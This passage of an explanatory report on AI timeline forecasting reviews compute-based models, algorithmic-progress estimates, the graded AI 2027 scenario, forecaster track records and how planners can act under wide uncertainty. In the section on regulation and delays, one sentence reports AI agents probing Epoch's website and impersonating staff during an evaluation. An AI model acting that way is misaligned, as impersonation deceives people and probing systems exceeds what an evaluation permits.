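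Growth of 10.7-fold a year moves the date for 10³⁵ FLOP from 2046, on Cotra's full path, to 2032. Most of that change comes from assumptions about the future. By 2025, this growth takes GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²⁸, while Cotra's inputs gave 2 × 10²⁷. The difference is a factor of seven, or a little over two years of growth in her forecast. The other twelve years or so depend on fast growth continuing through a period when she expected it to slow.

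### What Crox changed to get 2030

Davidson's model originally gave 2040 as the date of full economic automation. Crox uses this term for AI that could do any task people did in 2020 at a competitive price, after at most a year of adaptation. Crox made two changes to the model.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| With Epoch's growth rates | late 2034 |
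| With a lower computing requirement | 2032 |
| With both changes | late 2028 |

Epoch's numbers alone bring the date forward only to late 2034, although Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to them. The rest of the shift to 2030 comes from cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox then allowed for growth to slow as training runs became too expensive. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in his central scenario, 2026 in his aggressive one and 2035 in his conservative one. He gives 2030 as the mean.

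The lower requirement depends on a judgment about the AI systems of late 2024. Crox estimated that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and had been trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them, so a system that starts at 2.5% needs a little over five orders of magnitude more. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, and says that 0.25% or 15% would change the result substantially.

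Crox's rerun doesn't confirm the biological anchors behind Davidson's original requirement, because it replaces them with an estimate based on current systems.

In Crox's aggressive scenario, the leading companies' revenue grows at least tenfold during 2025 and AI can automate every task by the end of 2026. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, which fits the three- to tenfold growth in his central scenario. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models tested on tasks from Epoch's own staff's work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

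### How one study of image classifiers misled the forecast

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet halved every 16 months, which is equivalent to a gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to about 30%. Her adjustment made the error worse but did not cause most of it, because the twelve orders of magnitude would still take 18 years with a 68% gain.

Cotra's other evidence gave similar rates. The running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months for two decades, a 1.9-fold increase in speed each year. A 2013 study of progress in six fields suggested halving times of between 13 and 36 months. But Hernandez and Brown also reported faster gains outside image classification. In translation, for example, a newer model matched one from three years earlier with about 61 times less training computation,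 a gain of nearly fourfold a year.

Later research showed that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had found most of the simple ways to do it with less compute, whereas advanced language models still had plenty of room for improvement.

Studies of small models can also miss gains that appear only in large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Such improvements help little in small experiments and sometimes make results worse.

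Nostalgebraist, whose main objection concerned Moore's law, said in passing that Cotra's dates were less trustworthy because she had spent little time on this input. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who had two more years of data, also predicted faster algorithmic progress. He argued that the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for algorithmic progress and computing prices. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

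The threefold figure may need correcting. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates of three- to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on a single scale, gets results consistent with earlier research. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data are fixed, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

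The table shows what each estimate would imply if it held from 2025 onward. It assumes 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute in 2025 and 3.6-fold annual growth in physical computation.

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Date for 10³⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gains with model size and data fixed | 1.6-fold | 2034 |
| Computation needed in the main stage of training to match an earlier model, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 2032 |
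| The same for 2023 to 2025, including later stages of training, low estimate | 16-fold | 2029 |
| The same, high estimate | 60-fold | 2028 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A company that copies what a leading model can already do may save far more each year than the leader saves on doing something new. A few inefficient models can also distort an estimate. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, removing two models lowered one estimate from 1.76 to 1.64. If those figures are orders of magnitude per year, the annual gain falls from 58-fold to 44-fold.

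Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because some of the gain comes from better training data. If data improve more slowly than algorithms in future, the past total gain will be a poor guide to future progress.

### What a corrected forecast proves

Changing a forecast's inputs until it gives a plausible answer shows little unless someone knows the right answer. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* includes a failed Fermi estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States. It assumed that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that a sale takes two hours, and that a dealership has ten salespeople who each work 2,000 hours a year. These numbers give 6,000 dealerships, but the author reports about 60,000. With five hours per sale and four salespeople, the estimate rises to 37,500. We know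 the corrections helped because we can compare the new estimate with the real number.

There is no such number for AGI. Astral Codex Ten could compare the 2030 date only with current opinion, and many people who hold that opinion have looked at the same trends in computation. The corrected growth rates show when a given amount of computation might become available, but not how much AGI needs.

Part of the requirement will be tested sooner if the faster growth continues. The next table gives recalculated dates for when effective compute reaches each anchor's median.

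| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | At 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

So far, effective compute has passed only the lifetime anchor's median, and economic growth has not accelerated tenfold, which was Cotra's test for transformative AI. That counts against the anchor, but she gave it a weight of only 5%. The later dates are less reliable because they assume compute growth never slows. Crox expects energy supplies to become a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ FLOP of physical computation, and chip production and data at about 10³⁰.

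The short-horizon anchor remains mostly untested. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute will be about 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2026, a tenth of the anchor's median. Astral Codex Ten argues that the anchor has already failed, since AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. But Cotra's horizon describes the training examples, not the length of task the finished system can do.

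Astral Codex Ten also defends the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, leaving the plausible ones in the middle. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* compares this to an economist whose forecast for next year's growth looks sensible in the middle but gives the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens a 10% chance each. The comparison is deliberately exaggerated, but it makes the fair point that averaging can't make an unsound method informative, even though it removes random errors from several sound ones.

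The same critic doubts that growth in training computation explains recent progress. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models use more computation to reason before they answer, known as test-time compute. One commenter replied that this gave about two years of progress almost for free, but using much more of it soon costs more than hiring people. If the critic is right, a forecast could correctly predict the growth in effective compute and still miss one of the main causes of progress.

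### The ten steps in late 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave each of their ten steps until 2043, so no step can have failed yet. The table shows which way the evidence points for each.

| Step | 2023 estimate | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | Favourable, but AI still falls short on real work |
| Fast learning | 40% | Somewhat favourable, mostly from games |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | Favourable |
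| Cheap robots on a large scale | 60% | Too early to judge |
| Expansion of chips and electricity | 46% | Mixed |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Slightly unfavourable |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% | Slightly unfavourable |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Too early to judge |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Too early to judge |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | Too early to judge |

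The evidence on algorithms is strongest in mathematics and programming. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. By the end of 2025, the best system had scored 1.13 on METR's RE-Bench, where 1 is the standard set by human experts. These results make it harder to argue that current algorithms lack something fundamental. But the systems that failed Epoch's test in November were among the best available, so scoring well on tests doesn't yet mean a system can do nearly every job.

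Computer games offer a small test of fast learning. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play, which Cotra considers not far from what a ten-year-old would need. AI did worse at the newer card game *Slay the Spire 2*. Even with software designed for that game, AI agents won six of ten attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of the 21 attempts two levels higher. Learning a game also takes much less time than learning to be a chemist, and this step requires AGI to learn nearly every skilled job.

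The cost step depends mainly on how much computation AGI needs. Cotra guesses that a leading model performs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it produces. At 100 tokens a second, this is 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is 1/250 of the upper limit (10¹⁶) in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lowest-computation case. Raising the probability of that case from their 10% to 50%, and scaling down the others to match, would raise the step's probability from 16% to about 52% and the final answer from 0.4% to 1.3%. One objection is that a system able to do every job will need far more computation than today's models.

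Hardware has improved faster than they assumed, but this has less effect. They expected the computation a dollar buys to grow by 27% a year, whereas Epoch's figures are 35% to 60%. Growth of 35% a year would give a 90-fold improvement over 15 years, instead of their 38-fold. Even if a hundredfold improvement were certain, the step's probability would rise only to about 21%.

For the chip production step, the boom in AI spending is weaker evidence than it looks. Crox noted in early 2025 that the spending had not yet meaningfully increased chip production. AI companies had mostly been buying a larger share of existing output, which they can't do indefinitely, and the step requires factories to make many more chips.

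There is little evidence on delays caused by regulation or by AI itself. By August 2026 Cotra saw growing support for creating ways to deliberately slow AI development. In October, AI agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff during an evaluation by another company. Neither development has caused a delay of years, but both make a future delay a little easier to imagine.

The threat from war, pandemics and depressions shrinks slightly with each year in which none of them derails progress. If the risks are spread evenly over the twenty years, four years without a derailment would raise the chance of avoiding all three from 60% to 66%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would expect a smaller improvement for war, because they think the danger increases as AGI approaches.

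Evidence about software alone can no longer settle the dispute over their forecast. Even if the first three steps were certain, the probabilities of the other seven would multiply to only 10.4%. The low forecast increasingly depends on robots, factories and derailments, where the evidence is weakest. But if the software steps succeed early, the later estimates should also rise, because industry would have more years to build robots and factories.

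### AI 2027 graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project put many dated predictions in its AI 2027 scenario so that it could compare them with events. In early 2026 it graded the predictions for 2025. For each of 15 quantitative predictions, it calculated how fast real progress had been relative to the scenario, so a value of 0.5 means that progress was half as fast as predicted.

The project's overall figure was about 0.65, meaning that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. That scenario, published in April 2025, had AI taking over research during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At the slower rate, AI would start taking over research after 32 months, at the end of 2027, and finish in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computation and staff, the project moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

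The result depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computation, so the project averaged within categories first and got between 0.58 and 0.66. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The takeover of research would begin in about May 2027 using the median, and in about April 2028 using 0.58.

Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate. It described AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but were unreliable in practice, and specialised coding agents that were beginning to change programmers' work. It overstated the leading company's lead over its rivals, putting it at three to nine months when the project judged the real lead to be two months at most.

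The grade is a self-assessment, and its method assumes that one number can describe the pace of several years. Progress in 2025 may be a poor guide to 2026, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The grade also provides little evidence about whether automating coding will lead quickly to superintelligence, since the scenario placed that in 2027.

### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

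Forecasters who list their own successes can leave out their failures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited successful past predictions in support of their paper, including one from 2016 that highly automated cars would not be close to market by 2021. Allyn-Feuer acknowledged that luck had helped and that other predictions had turned out less well. Asking many people the same questions in advance is a fairer test. A group called AI Digest surveyed 421 people in this way, and Epoch AI compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

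| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
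| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for two of the five tests. Forecasters expected too much progress in fixing software problems and too little in cybersecurity and computer use. They were further off on effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost twice its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast.

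An outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. The $4.7 billion figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion.

The forecasters also underestimated some dangers. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Epoch thinks many forecasters doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. It cites another study in which biology experts and forecasters with excellent records made the same mistake.

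Cotra's predictions for 2026 show a similar mixture. She chose an easier and a harder milestone in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of reaching each easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of reaching each harder one. At those odds, we would expect AI to reach about five of the ten. By mid-August she judged that AI had clearly reached two, had probably reached a third, and had arguably reached a fourth by solving open problems in mathematics. No AI was close to planning a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

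She did not automatically bring her longer-range forecasts forward to match. Her milestones had to be easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

Good one-year forecasts also don't show who is right about the longer term. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Cotra came third out of 421, five years after publishing a median estimate of 2052 that now looks much too late. People who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they have different views on how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers.

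## Planning with a wide range of dates

Governments, companies and individuals have to act before forecasters agree on a date for transformative AI. Someone who begins a five-year project in 2026 is betting that AI will not make it pointless before 2031.

### The forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project published a forecast with much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

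The table compares this with other central estimates. The dates for Dwarkesh Patel, Toby Ord and Ege Erdil come from Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*.

| Forecaster | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 |
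| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI | about 2033 |
| Toby Ord, early 2026 | AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned | 2038 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 |

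Kokotajlo's April forecast for the automated coder is probably out of date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), and an AI that can replace the best researchers could presumably replace programmers too.

Much of the spread comes from different definitions, but people also disagree about the same event. The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Naam argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Todd (2026), however, finds in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters expected too little progress over the previous 18 months.

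A planner also has to adjust a conditional forecast for the chance that its condition fails. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down. A planner who sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent the event by then should use 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

### Deciding with a distribution

For many decisions, the useful number is the probability that AI arrives before a certain deadline. If a precaution costs $C$ and prevents harm worth $B$ when AI arrives before the deadline, it is worth taking on average when

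$$p \times B > C$$

where $p$ is the probability of arrival by then. The precaution therefore pays whenever $p$ is above $C/B$.

Suppose a labour ministry fears that AI will put millions out of work within five years. For $20 million, it can draft an emergency income-support law and test the payment system. For another $250 million, it can train enough staff to run the scheme from the first day and keep them for five years. Each measure would prevent an additional $1 billion of harm if the job losses come within the five years, and would be useless otherwise.

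| Measure | Cost | Expected benefit at 10% | Expected benefit at 40% | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the law and test payments | $20 million | $100 million | $400 million | 2% |
| Train and keep staff | $250 million | $100 million | $400 million | 25% |

The ministry should draft the law whether the probability is 10% or 40%, so it does not need to settle the forecasters' disagreement first. It should hire the staff at 40% but not at 10%. If it used general forecasts of transformative AI as a guide to job losses, it would not hire on Ord's estimate of about 20% within five years.

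The median date is a poor guide to either choice. Whether the probability of transformative AI within five years is 10% or 40%, the median date is more than five years away, so a ministry that prepared only for that date would do nothing in either case.

Better evidence is valuable when the best choice changes within the plausible range. Suppose the ministry thinks that 10% and 40% are equally likely to be right. The average is 25%, so hiring now would gain nothing on balance. If one more year of evidence would show which figure is right, the ministry could wait and hire only if it is 40%. It would then gain $150 million half the time, or $75 million on average.

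Waiting is also risky, because the job losses might come during that year. If 8 of the 40 percentage points fall in that year, the average gain drops to $45 million. The ministry should still wait to hire, but it has no reason to delay the $20 million measure.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord argues that the evidence is too weak to justify a narrow range of dates, so nobody should have short or long timelines. Informed people disagree by decades, and they bring different kinds of expertise that no single person can fully judge. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that the informed people who disagree with it are very unlikely to be right.

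His other reason is that many of these people are unsure themselves. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is wider, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

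Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms. It gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong term.

The argument is better support for using a wide range of dates than for choosing any particular range. Planners cannot work out from disagreement alone how much weight to give each expert, and the experts are not fully independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people most worried about extreme risks as a small world whose premises are still hotly contested.

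Even a wide distribution can give too little probability to the outcomes that matter. The AI Futures Project takes METR's report to mean that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7 by November. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model gave too little probability to fast progress. A plan therefore has to allow for changes in the forecast as well as for the range it gives today.

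### Long projects and a portfolio of work

Ord's main conclusion for individuals is that a project can be worth starting even if transformative AI might arrive before it pays off. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and find readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five. If the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value is about 80% of what it would otherwise be.

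He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for the chance that transformative AI arrives early. The best option is often several times better than the second best, so it can lose much of its value and still come first.

This conclusion depends on the probability of early arrival. If a book is worth twice as much as the best short project, it is the better choice as long as the chance of AI arriving first is below 50%. Ord's 20% is well below that. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives 35% to 65% before 2028 alone, so for someone who accepts the upper end, the short project is the better choice.

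Ord also points out an advantage of short projects that his 80% figure leaves out. Few people work on AI safety and governance now compared with the number he expects later, so an extra person can achieve more today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

A community can spread its work across several possible arrival dates, which one person usually cannot do. Ord recommends giving early arrival more weight than its probability alone justifies, because the world will be least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities give it too little weight. People who already work on AI risk may give it too much, and he recommends that they put more effort into training students, founding research fields and other work that takes at least five years.

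Work aimed at later dates must also suit a different world. Ord expects that 2035 will have different politicians, perhaps different leading companies, and core technologies that may have changed as much as they did in the previous nine years, when language models first appeared. Approaches that depend on today's companies and officials would then be less useful, while some that are politically impossible now may become realistic.

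### RAND's recommendations

RAND's review gives governments similar advice but separates the parts of a forecast that deserve trust from those that don't. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computation informative because they follow from the economics of hardware. They add that large investments reflect the informed judgment of people who could lose money, and that scaling laws have held fairly regularly in experiments.

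They are much less confident in the arrival dates that forecasters derive from these trends, because few independent teams have tested the most influential models and benchmarks often become too easy within two years. They treat surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent methods, so they regard the move towards earlier dates across all three as a meaningful signal. They probably overstate this independence, since survey respondents and Metaculus users can read the same compute-based forecasts.

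Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick situations that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and work out possible responses. Sarma and colleagues think that even a government that considers an early arrival of AGI unlikely should plan for it in the same way.

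They would also match each policy to the evidence most relevant to it. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, and workforce policies to observed effects such as job losses. Support for innovation should continue whatever the forecast. Waiting for job losses before acting is risky if they come quickly, so the ministry in the example drafts its law in advance.

The review gives two examples of triggers, observations that should make a government reconsider any plan based on a late date. One is that AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own, and the other is that AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

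The first trigger may be close, since METR's November measurements imply that in less than six months AI systems will handle three-week tasks. But that is for a 50% success rate on test tasks, and Naam's figures for real work are much lower. A usable trigger has to specify the success rate and the kind of project, or officials will argue about whether it has happened.

The second depends on information that companies control. Thezvi reports that Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Outsiders cannot verify this without the evidence that Anthropic withheld. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to measure how automated their research is in a standard way and perhaps share the results, but acknowledge that competition gives each company a reason not to go first.

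Their other main proposal is to ask conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change if governments restricted the supply of chips. An official can't tell from the probability of AGI by 2030 alone whether a particular policy would help. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the same case. It notes, however, that AI forecasting systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, though they now match top humans on ordinary ones.

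Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about cause and effect. If governments are more likely to regulate AI when it is advancing quickly, AGI may arrive sooner on average in worlds with regulation, even if regulation delays it.

GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted the RAND review. The companies that make these models have a strong interest in how people view the future of AI, yet the review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

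The columnist Tim Harford argues in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* that much of the value of scenario planning comes from bringing experts and decision-makers together to think about the unexpected. People who ask a language model for finished scenarios miss some of that thinking.

### How published forecasts affect decisions

Many readers take a published median as a prediction. Ord complains that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start objecting that nothing has happened. He expects this to damage the reputation of AI 2027 and people associated with it, because many news outlets reported its illustrative scenario as a firm forecast.

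In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland defends using a single detailed story. Vague claims are more likely to come true, but he thinks specific ones are useful even when each is improbable, because they force people to work out how events might unfold. The drawback is that readers remember the year but not its probability. The project has made this harder to avoid by adding "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" to the title of its November update. An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of improvements in which AI builds better AI. The title omits both the 35% to 65% range and the assumption of no slowdown.

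A wide range creates the opposite danger, because officials can use it to justify doing nothing. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The mayor can't wait for certainty either, because by then only crude emergency measures will be left. thezvi proposes that a good plan for AI should not fail if superintelligence arrives in 2027, and should have a fallback if it arrives later.

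Acting on a forecast can also change the race it describes. Ord writes that when the White House drafted its limits on chip exports to China, it considered the risk that they would push China to build a stronger chip industry of its own. But it focused on short timelines, in which China would have little time to catch up. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to do so. A belief in early dates may therefore have helped to create a stronger competitor for a later race.

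An early forecast could also encourage companies to move faster to avoid losing to a rival. The AI Futures Project instead uses its November forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because it thinks companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If that argument succeeds, 2027 will pass without such a system, and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right, because it assumed that no one would slow down.
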